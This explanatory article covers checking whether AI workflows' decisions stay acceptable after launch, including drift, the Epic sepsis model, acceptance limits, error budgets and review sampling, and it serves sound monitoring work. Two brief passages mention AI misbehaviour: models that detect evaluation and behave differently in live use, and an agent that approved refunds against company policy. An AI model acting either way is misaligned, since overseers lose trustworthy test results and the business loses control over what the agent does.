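# Checking whether the decisions and outcomes of AI workflows remain acceptable over time

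## What is checked once an AI workflow is running, and why are tests before launch not enough?

An AI workflow is a business process in which an AI system produces outputs, makes decisions or takes actions, alone or with people. Lenders use such workflows to score loan applications, shops to set prices and settle complaints, and hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse. Before launch, an organisation normally tests the system on past or invented cases. After launch, people monitor the workflow by collecting evidence from live operation and judging whether it still does what they want. Some of this monitoring is ordinary technical upkeep, such as checking that the service responds and how fast. It is harder to check whether the decisions are right and their consequences acceptable.

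A retailer might use an AI agent, a language model that can look up orders and issue payments, to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent pays or refuses each request, or passes it to an employee. If it gets 2% of them wrong at launch, it makes 200 wrong decisions a month. It pays some customers who aren't due a refund under the policy, refuses some who are, and passes some easy cases to employees unnecessarily. Whether 200 errors are tolerable depends on the retailer's acceptance limit, the value of a measure beyond which it no longer accepts the results.

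### From input to downstream effect

Between a customer's message and its final consequences lie several links, and the retailer can measure something different at each.

| Link | In the refund workflow | What the retailer can measure | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Message, photo, order record | Missing fields, age of the records, mix of products and reasons | At once |
| Output | The agent's assessment that the item arrived broken | Share of each kind of assessment; agreement with a human reviewer | At once; after review |
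| Decision | Pay, refuse or pass to a person | Share of each decision; errors against the policy | At once; after review |
| Action | Money leaves the account, or a refusal goes out | Sums paid, duplicate payments, reversals by staff | Minutes to days |
| Outcome | The customer accepts, appeals, disputes the card charge or stops buying | Successful appeals, disputes, repeat purchases | Weeks to months |
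| Downstream effect | Word spreads that damage claims are easy money; appeals fill the staff's day | Claim patterns, workload, errors in later stages that reuse the data | Months, if ever |

A fault can occur at any link in the chain while the earlier links still work correctly. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain and reports what 37 practitioners, in seven focus groups at six companies, track along it. One participant described mistakes in the rules that turn a model's predictions into actions. In these cases the rule change is technically valid and the system runs normally, but the action is wrong. Another participant estimated that their organisation had about a hundred times as many such rules as models.

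Monitoring was less common for the actions and outcomes of a workflow than for its data and predictions. Teams in six of the seven focus groups tracked the distribution of the model's predictions, and teams in five tracked the data reaching the model. Teams in only four tracked the actions, and teams in four tracked the outcomes. One reason was that feedback arrived late. Another was that many factors affect a sales figure at once, so teams could not attribute a change in it to the model. Seven focus groups are too few to give rates for whole industries, but a wider review found a similar pattern. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that monitoring concentrated on the step from prepared input to model output, and that no source covered the entire system.

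Reviewers can judge a decision against its true label, the verified answer or outcome for that case. For a loan, the true label is whether the borrower repaid, and for a refund, it is what a careful reviewer finds was due after reading the file and the policy. True labels take time and money to obtain, so organisations often use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Complaints are a common proxy and are quick to count, but customers who are refunded too much have no reason to complain, so a retailer that watches only complaints will miss overpayments. Outcomes analysis, a term used in bank supervision, means comparing a system's outputs with the corresponding real-world results. The retailer does this when warehouse staff inspect returned items and someone compares their findings with the agent's earlier assessments.

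Monitoring in the broad sense covers much more than this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) distinguish six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. The categories are functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operational (whether the service is steady), human factors (how people and the system interact), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues do not sort these by whether they concern outcomes, but on their definitions, large-scale impacts covers downstream effects, and functionality covers the correctness of outputs and decisions and, where true labels exist, outcomes. Human factors partly concerns outcomes, through what users experience. Operational monitoring does not cover outcomes, so every operational measure could be normal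 in a month when the agent refused every valid claim.

### Silent failure

Engineers call it silent failure when a service keeps running and returns well-formed responses but makes wrong decisions. For example, a refund agent that rejects a valid claim still sends a polite email and records a normal log entry. Conventional software sometimes fails silently too, but many of its faults cause a crash or an error message.

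Such faults can last. A participant in the study by Leest and colleagues recalled a data filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of the team's data for some months before the team noticed. Digital Today describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. The same article relays an IBM executive's account of a customer service agent that approved refunds against the company's policy. These anecdotes are second-hand, but the mechanism is plain enough. Each production order or refund was valid in form, and the harm came from the total.

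The people who work alongside an AI system are sometimes the first to notice a problem. A wrong stock count, for example, is not apparent until somebody checks the shelf. Starbucks scrapped an automated tool for counting milk, syrups and other stock nine months after deployment, following reports of inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why a good test result goes out of date

Even a careful test before launch covers little of what happens in live use. Rao and colleagues note that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in live use. A test can also miss rare faults because it includes too few cases. Suppose one refund request in 2,000 triggers a serious fault, such as a double payment on orders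 split across two cards, and the retailer tries 500 cases before launch. The chance that the test contains no such request is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%. In live use, the fault would occur about five times a month.

Rare faults are there from the start, but other faults appear because something changes, and the change need not be in the AI system. Suppose that at launch 80% of refund requests concern clothing, where the agent errs in 1% of cases, and 20% concern electronics, where it errs in 6%. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. After Christmas, electronics make up half of all requests. The rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%, or 350 wrong decisions a month, even though the agent is as accurate on each kind of request as before. This is data drift, a change in how often each kind of input x occurs, written P(x). Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability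 that y is the correct answer given the input x. For example, a photo of a smashed vase becomes weaker evidence of damage once customers can generate such photos with AI. Checks on the inputs alone can miss concept drift entirely, because the messages and photos may look the same as before.

Drift is also often harmless. A sales campaign or a public holiday shifts the figures without making any decision worse. Leest and colleagues note that the size and source of a shift don't show whether anyone needs to intervene.

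People also change the system itself. Many companies run their agents on a supplier's model, and a new version can treat borderline cases differently even if it is better on average. Changes to the instructions around the model also matter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained of poor quality while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stayed the same. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the surrounding product. In one of them, on April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy to the system prompt (the standing text that accompanies every request). Together with other prompt edits, this made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

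The usual checks worked poorly in this case. According to Anthropic, the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. A retailer that buys access to a model has fewer ways to detect such problems than the company that built it. A log that records only the model's version number would have shown none of these changes.

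Broken data feeds are probably more common. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in the focus groups and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team found that a table had not refreshed, so a second table built on it was missing a part. Another spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a configuration change far upstream. Text can also become outdated. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links crashes of Amazon's retail website to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old wiki. A refund agent working from last year's returns policy would cause no crash, so its errors would be harder to notice.

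Finally, users adapt to the workflow. Customers learn which phrases lead to quick payment and share them. Employees who have seen the agent get a hundred cases right stop reading the next one closely. A test set built before launch can't contain this behaviour, because it develops only once people use the workflow.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a system whose results fell short unnoticed is a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so the model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it is high. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation reports, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

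In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, testing the model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. For the true label, they combined public health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, because an alert would then be too late to serve as a warning.

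Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33%. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received timely antibiotics through ordinary care.

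Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve, the usual summary measure, of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these proxies learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss cases.

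Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh granted that the company's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but argued that the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. This is not clearly a case of drift, because nobody had shown that the model ever performed well at Michigan, but it shows that a supplier's test result may not hold where the model is used, and that this can go unnoticed there. One reason, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, is that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from that how the model performs across a population.

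Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found a pooled result of 0.65, with large differences between sites. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

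Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model trains on local data and uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, as its label, which answers the main objections to the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that the new model performed better, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one hospital to another would have given quite different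 results.

The new study has a weakness that any check on a live system may share. Alerts can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to help identify cases, so an alert may have helped produce the label that counted it as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. They did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

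## What counts as an acceptable outcome, and who sets the limits?

In the refund example, the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 3.5% after Christmas because customers returned more electronics. Whether that is too high depends on the retailer's acceptance limit. Suppose the limit is 3% of decisions, or 300 errors in a month of 10,000 requests. Somebody has to choose this limit, unlike a control limit, which is calculated from the data to separate real change from chance. Different ways of choosing an acceptance limit can give different results for the same workflow.

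A numerical limit means little without a stated way to measure results against it. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes of a consultation. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. A retailer could therefore exceed its 3% limit in March because its reviewers became stricter, even if its agent works exactly as it did in February.

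### The people the system replaces

One natural starting point for setting a limit is the error rate of the people who did the work before. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department introduced an AI system that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The team had planned the workflow for almost a year and validated the system against local experts, but they asked what error rate was acceptable only after the system misclassified its first patient.

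In an informal poll at a morning conference, the 44 staff whose answers were kept would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers, but in only 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had put the human error rate on this task at 10–14%, measured against experts, and the AI's at 13%. The AI therefore made errors about as often as people did, but nearly twice as often as the staff would accept. The poll was small and no patients took part, but it shows how far apart two reasonable-looking limits can be.

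The best argument for using the human baseline is that people would otherwise do the work. If the retailer's employees get 4% of refunds wrong, rejecting an agent that gets 3% wrong means more customers are mistreated, even if mistakes by a machine make people more uneasy. Measuring the baseline can also show that people perform worse than assumed. Amsterdam measured it when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But the city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. According to a city official's figures, more than half of all investigations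 of applications found no wrongdoing.

The best argument against the baseline is that equal error rates can conceal unequal harm. Employees misread a returns policy in different ways, so a customer who appeals may reach one who reads it correctly, whereas an agent can repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Two participants in a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, raised this concern, saying that one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while a systematic fault in an AI could be catastrophic. Most of the women expected technology not to make mistakes. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a survey of 3,086 people in Germany, found a similar attitude outside medicine. Respondents underestimated how often the algorithms err, and would accept even fewer errors than they estimated.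 An organisation can reasonably discount part of this low tolerance for error as unfamiliarity with how often anyone errs, but the worry about repeated errors is sound.

The baseline is also hard to define. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether a system should be compared with the average person or the best one, and whether a system that wins on one measure must win on all of them. The answer depends on the system's job. In their example, an AI that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups for skin cancer should outperform dermatologists, while one that only adds a check to visits to a general practitioner could do less well and still help. Baselines also go out of date. Once the retailer has moved its refund staff to other work, it can no longer observe their error rate, so after two years it is comparing the agent with a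 two-year-old figure.

Human performance works best as a minimum standard, with the same reviewers assessing the agent and people on the same cases and measuring each kind of error separately. An agent that falls below that minimum needs another justification. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that a shortage of radiologists might make slightly worse readings worth having. Even an agent that meets the minimum may not be good enough if people did the job badly.

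### What the errors cost

An error rate counts every error as equal. Expected loss weights each kind by its cost. With N decisions a month, if a share p₁ are wrong payments costing c₁ each and a share p₂ are wrongful refusals costing c₂ each, the expected monthly loss is

L = N × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂).

Suppose a wrong payment costs the retailer $40, and a wrongful refusal costs $200 in staff time, card disputes and lost future purchases. The table shows three months in which the agent is exactly at the 3% limit.

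| Wrong payments | Wrongful refusals | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 × $40 = $12,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 × $40 + 100 × $200 = $28,000 |
| 0 | 300 | 300 × $200 = $60,000 |

If the retailer accepts losses of up to $15,000 a month, the first month is acceptable and the other two are not. With 300 errors, losses stay within that limit only if no more than 18 are wrongful refusals. The two limits can also conflict the other way. The 350 errors after Christmas break the 3% limit, but if all of them were wrong payments, they would cost $14,000, which is within the loss limit.

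Both costs are estimates, and the $200 figure is the less certain one. The retailer can check how wrong that figure would have to be to change the verdict. In the second month, the loss would fall to $15,000 only if a wrongful refusal cost $70 or less, so the retailer can call that month unacceptable without knowing the exact cost.

A more serious difficulty is deciding whose loss counts. When the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund and the customer gives up, the retailer's accounts show $40 saved. A limit based only on short-term costs to the business would therefore reward the agent for refusing valid claims. The retailer has to put a dollar value on the customer's loss as well, which is more a moral judgement than an accounting one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the related point that when a measure combines several others, its weights contain value judgements that an outsider can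 hardly recover afterwards. They favour reporting the components separately. For refunds, that means setting one limit on the total loss and another on wrongful refusals, so that a fall in overpayments can't offset a rise in wrongful refusals.

### Error budgets

Software reliability engineers have long permitted a limited amount of failure. They set a target for a service, called a service level objective, and the gap between that target and perfection is the service's error budget. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) gives the standard example of a service that must be available 99.9% of the time, and so may be down for 43 minutes in 30 days.

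Developers want to release changes, but changes cause failures, so a budget settles in advance how many failures the team may risk. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy written for Google, requires a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks to stop all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write an analysis of what went wrong.

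For refunds, a 3% limit gives the agent a budget of 300 errors a month. At the launch rate of 2%, it makes 200 errors, leaving 100 that the retailer might risk on a new model version. At 3.5%, it uses up the budget on about the 26th day of a 30-day month. A single fault that caused more than 60 wrong decisions would require a written analysis.

The analogy has weak points. A server records its own failed requests, but people have to review refund decisions to find the wrong ones, so the retailer can only estimate how much of its budget it has used. Halting releases helps when releases cause the failures, but the Christmas errors came from a change in what customers bought. The word "budget" also makes it sound as if the organisation is entitled to a certain number of failures. That is harmless for slow web pages, but a customer wrongly refused a refund is harmed even when the retailer is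 within its budget.

### Legal floors and absolute bans

Some limits are set from outside and apply even if an organisation calculates that the benefits of breaching them outweigh the harms. A legal floor is the minimum that the law requires, though it is often not a number. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, a category that covers many uses in education, law enforcement and public services. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling had established what "appropriate" means. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the state's financial regulator told insurers not to use AI systems or outside data unless an assessment shows no unfair discrimination. It also told them to look for a less biased alternative if the assessment finds a disproportionate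 effect on a demographic group, a duty they cannot meet by reaching a particular error rate.

An organisation can also decide that certain errors must never happen, whatever the savings elsewhere. The retailer might forbid its agent to send money to an account other than the one that paid, or to show one customer another's address. Sampling can't confirm that a limit of zero holds. If reviewers check 500 random cases and find no such error, the true rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as 0.6%, or 60 cases a month. The organisation therefore needs to enforce a ban with a technical block, such as payment software that rejects transfers to any other account, and handle every breach as an incident.

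Amsterdam's welfare model shows how demanding a ban on unintended discrimination can be. The city ran a live pilot from April to August 2023. It reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center reported that the pilot found the system still not "fair and effective". In November 2023 the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model would prevent unintended discrimination, as it required. Hardly any system could meet a condition that requires certainty, and the city had found bias among its caseworkers too. The decision is still defensible if one thinks a government's duty to be cautious with people applying for welfare outweighs a gain in average accuracy.

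### A limit on the wrong measure

All these methods depend on the organisation measuring the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) shows what can happen when it isn't. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm in the study predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year as a proxy for how much care they would need. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

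The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's costs and health over the next year. They took costs from insurance claims and assessed health from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at a given score. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the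 same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute the difference in spending to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and bias in dealings with doctors. When they simulated swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in health closed, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm would have passed if the hospital had set a limit on the error in predicted costs, even with the error measured separately by race. A stricter limit would not have helped, because a perfect forecast of unequal spending reproduces the inequality. The doctors who made the final choice corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

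The remedy was to change what the model predicted. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is much closer to the programme's purpose than cost is, but it is still a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Neither target measures who would benefit most from the programme.

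The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the company, unpaid, towards a new release.

The company was less accommodating in public. The study had not named the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. The day the journal issue came out, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, calling on the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive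 of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many other data elements to select patients. UnitedHealth's reply was accurate, but in making it the company conceded the researchers' point that the product met its specification and hospitals were using it for something else.

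### Who decides

The manager who runs the refund workflow usually proposes the limit, because they know what errors cost and what the alternatives are, but they also benefit from a generous limit. Banks deal with this conflict by giving the risk function a say. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, leaves performance thresholds to each bank but recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. Standing matters as much as expertise, because a risk officer who can't hold up the launch can only advise against a 3% limit.

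The people affected by decisions know things that those setting the limits don't, such as how a wrongful refusal affects someone who needed $40 that week. Amsterdam consulted a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and other variables in response but continued the pilot. Consultation improved the model but didn't give the council a veto. No error rate would have answered the council's main objection. Asking affected people only how many errors they would accept leaves out the question of whether to use the system at all.

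Regulators set the outer limits and, as in New York, can shift the burden of proof to the company. Within those limits, someone has to settle disagreements, and under Thurgood's policy that is the chief technology officer. A retailer might choose an executive whose bonus doesn't depend on the refund workflow. Someone also has to set limits for particular groups of customers, since the average can be acceptable even when the rate for some groups is not.

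### Changing a limit

A limit that was right at launch can become wrong even if the agent stays the same. If the average wrong payment rises from $40 to $60, then 300 of them cost $18,000 instead of $12,000, and the retailer must lower its limit from 3% to 2% to keep the loss where it was. If a new model makes half as many errors for the same price, a 3% limit that was reasonable a year earlier becomes hard to defend. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to judge accuracy against the general state of the art and maintain it throughout the system's life. Norms can also change, for example if customers come to expect a human review of every refusal.

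Some of these changes justify a looser limit, but loosening it is risky. Suppose the refund manager sees the 3.5% after Christmas and proposes a new limit of 4%. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the agent is as accurate on each product as before and electronics are harder. But the manager also has a strong motive to find such an argument, because the alternative is to spend money on the problem. If the retailer raises the limit each time the agent breaks it, the limit will only reflect the agent's current performance. People can also set a limit too strictly after a failure. The Copenhagen team tried to choose a limit just after one, and were surprised by how sceptical it had made them.

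Writing the limit down beforehand, with a date, makes both mistakes easier to see. Thurgood's policy has an author, an approver, an approval date in February 2018 and a date for revisiting it a year later. It also lists the causes that excuse an overspent budget, such as a company-wide network failure, so nobody can invent an excuse during the incident. The companion document, Thurgood's *Example SLO Document* (2018), states where its targets came from. Some come from four weeks of measured performance, rounded to be slightly easier to meet, and the author picked the rest. Nobody had checked whether the targets matched what users experience, and a footnote explains that later readers need to know this before they rely on the figures. Both documents are templates and contain no evidence that dated limits restrain anyone, but they take almost no effort to copy.

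For the refund agent, the entry might set limits of 3% wrong decisions and 18 wrongful refusals a month, as judged by two reviewers against the current policy. It would give the basis for those limits, which is a tolerated loss of $15,000 and costs of $40 and $200. It would also record that the head of risk approved them on October 1, with a review due on April 1 or if either cost changes by a quarter. A manager who wants a 4% limit in January then has to say which of those facts has changed. If the case is good, the head of risk can approve a new limit from February, but January stays on record as a breach.

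## How can thousands of outputs and decisions be graded?

The retailer can apply its limit of 3% wrong decisions only if it can find out how many of its 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong. Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour takes five minutes to read a refund file and compare the agent's decision with the policy. Grading the whole month would take 833 hours and cost $25,000. That is the work of about five full-time employees, so the retailer would have to restaff the department it automated. It can spend less by having people grade only a sample, having software do the grading, or combining the two.

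| Grader | Catches | Misses | Cost for 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Refunds above the price paid, double payments, claims after the deadline | Anything that takes judgement, such as whether a photo shows damage | Almost nothing once written |
| Human reviewers | Misread policies, implausible stories, unfairness that nobody wrote a rule for | Rare errors, and errors that the agent's answer makes look right | $25,000 |
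| AI judge (a language model that grades the agent's work) | Many errors of reading and judgement that rules miss | Errors that it is prone to itself, or that its instructions don't cover | $2 to $16 |

The figures for the AI judge use prices from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), which reports $0.000195 per grade for a cheap model and $0.00156 for a strong one, with about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input. Grading a refund file with photos and a long chat would cost several times more, but still far less than paying an employee to grade it. Fixed rules are cheap enough to run on every case. But a rule uses the same records as the agent, so if the order table shows the wrong delivery date, the rule will pass the same late claims that the agent paid.

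### Which cases to grade

In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. The standard error measures how far the sample's error rate typically falls from the true one. If a share p of all decisions is wrong and reviewers grade a sample of n decisions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 reviews and a true error rate of 2%, that is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would have an error rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. A sample can therefore exceed the 3% limit by chance in a month when the true rate is below it, and the more months the retailer tests, the more likely this is to happen at least once. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews, but 400 reviews give nearly the same precision for a million decisions as for 10,000.

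For a stratified sample, the retailer divides the decisions into groups and draws from each. With the launch mix of 80% clothing (1% errors) and 20% electronics (6%), a random sample of 400 would include about 80 electronics cases, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the electronics error rate. Reviewing 200 cases from each group lowers that to 1.7 points and slightly reduces the standard error of the overall rate, to 0.66 points. The retailer must weight the groups by their real shares to get the overall rate of 2%. Without the weighting, the result would be about 3.5%, and the retailer would wrongly believe it had broken its limit.

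Tracking groups of cases separately also helps reveal faults confined to one group. Li simulated a mild decline in quality in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a strong judge graded 30% of cases. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it on the same budget.

Risk-weighted sampling gives a case a higher chance of review if an error is more likely or would cost more. To estimate the total number of errors, each error found is counted as 1 divided by its case's chance of review. Suppose the retailer reviews all 200 refunds above $500 and a random 2% (196) of the other 9,800. Reviewers find 10 errors among the large refunds and 4 among the rest. Each of those 4 represents 50 errors, so the estimate is 10 + 4 × 50 = 210 wrong decisions, or 2.1%. The retailer has caught 10 expensive errors, but its estimate of the overall error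 rate is less certain than with a simple random sample. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, because 200 of the 210 estimated errors come from only four cases.

Selecting cases by how uncertain they are can make estimates more precise. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) explains how people can grade more of the cases where a model is unsure and still get a valid confidence interval. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget among several machine graders with different prices, and sends people the cases where those graders leave the most doubt.

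Reviewing only flagged cases doesn't give an overall error rate, although reviewers find more errors per hour that way. Suppose rules and complaints flag 500 of a month's 10,000 decisions, and reviewers find that 150 of those 500 are wrong. That 30% error rate applies only to the flagged cases. If 1% of the other 9,500 decisions are wrong, the month has 245 errors and is within the limit. If 3% are wrong, it has 435 and is well over. Successful appeals leave a similar gap because, like complaints, they miss overpayments.

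Hospitals face the same problem. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 scans. Specialists reviewed only 2.2% of the negative cases because reviewing all of them was not feasible, so the study may have undercounted missed clots, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The retailer can avoid this undercount by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and weighting it as above.

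### How human reviewers err

Reviewers disagree with each other, and a simple agreement rate can hide how much. Suppose two reviewers each mark 3% of decisions as wrong. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on 94.2% of cases, because most decisions pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Reviewers who agree on 96% of cases have a kappa of only (0.96 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942) = 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value that low often means the policy is ambiguous, and the retailer should clarify it before measuring anything against it.

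People are also bad at finding rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply making targets rarer has raised the share people miss in experiments from 10% to 30–40%. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern to novices. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people miss rare targets more often as a session goes on. These experiments involved searching images, so the figures may not apply to refund files, but a reviewer who has passed 49 correct decisions in a row is also looking for something rare.

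One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays known to contain one, or a short block in which half did. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, so the retailer would have to plant wrongful refusals as well as wrong payments. It would exclude the planted cases from its error rate but could use them to measure the share of errors each reviewer finds.

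Reviewers also tend to adopt the machine's answer when they see it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 people. In the main part, participants labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. These majority decisions matched 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when participants worked unaided, and 81–87% when they saw the suggestions.

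The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. The average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions. The suggestions didn't save any time. The themes were subjective and unaided people often disagreed, so some participants may have learned from good suggestions. But a retailer can't use grades produced this way to check its agent, because the agent's answers have influenced them.

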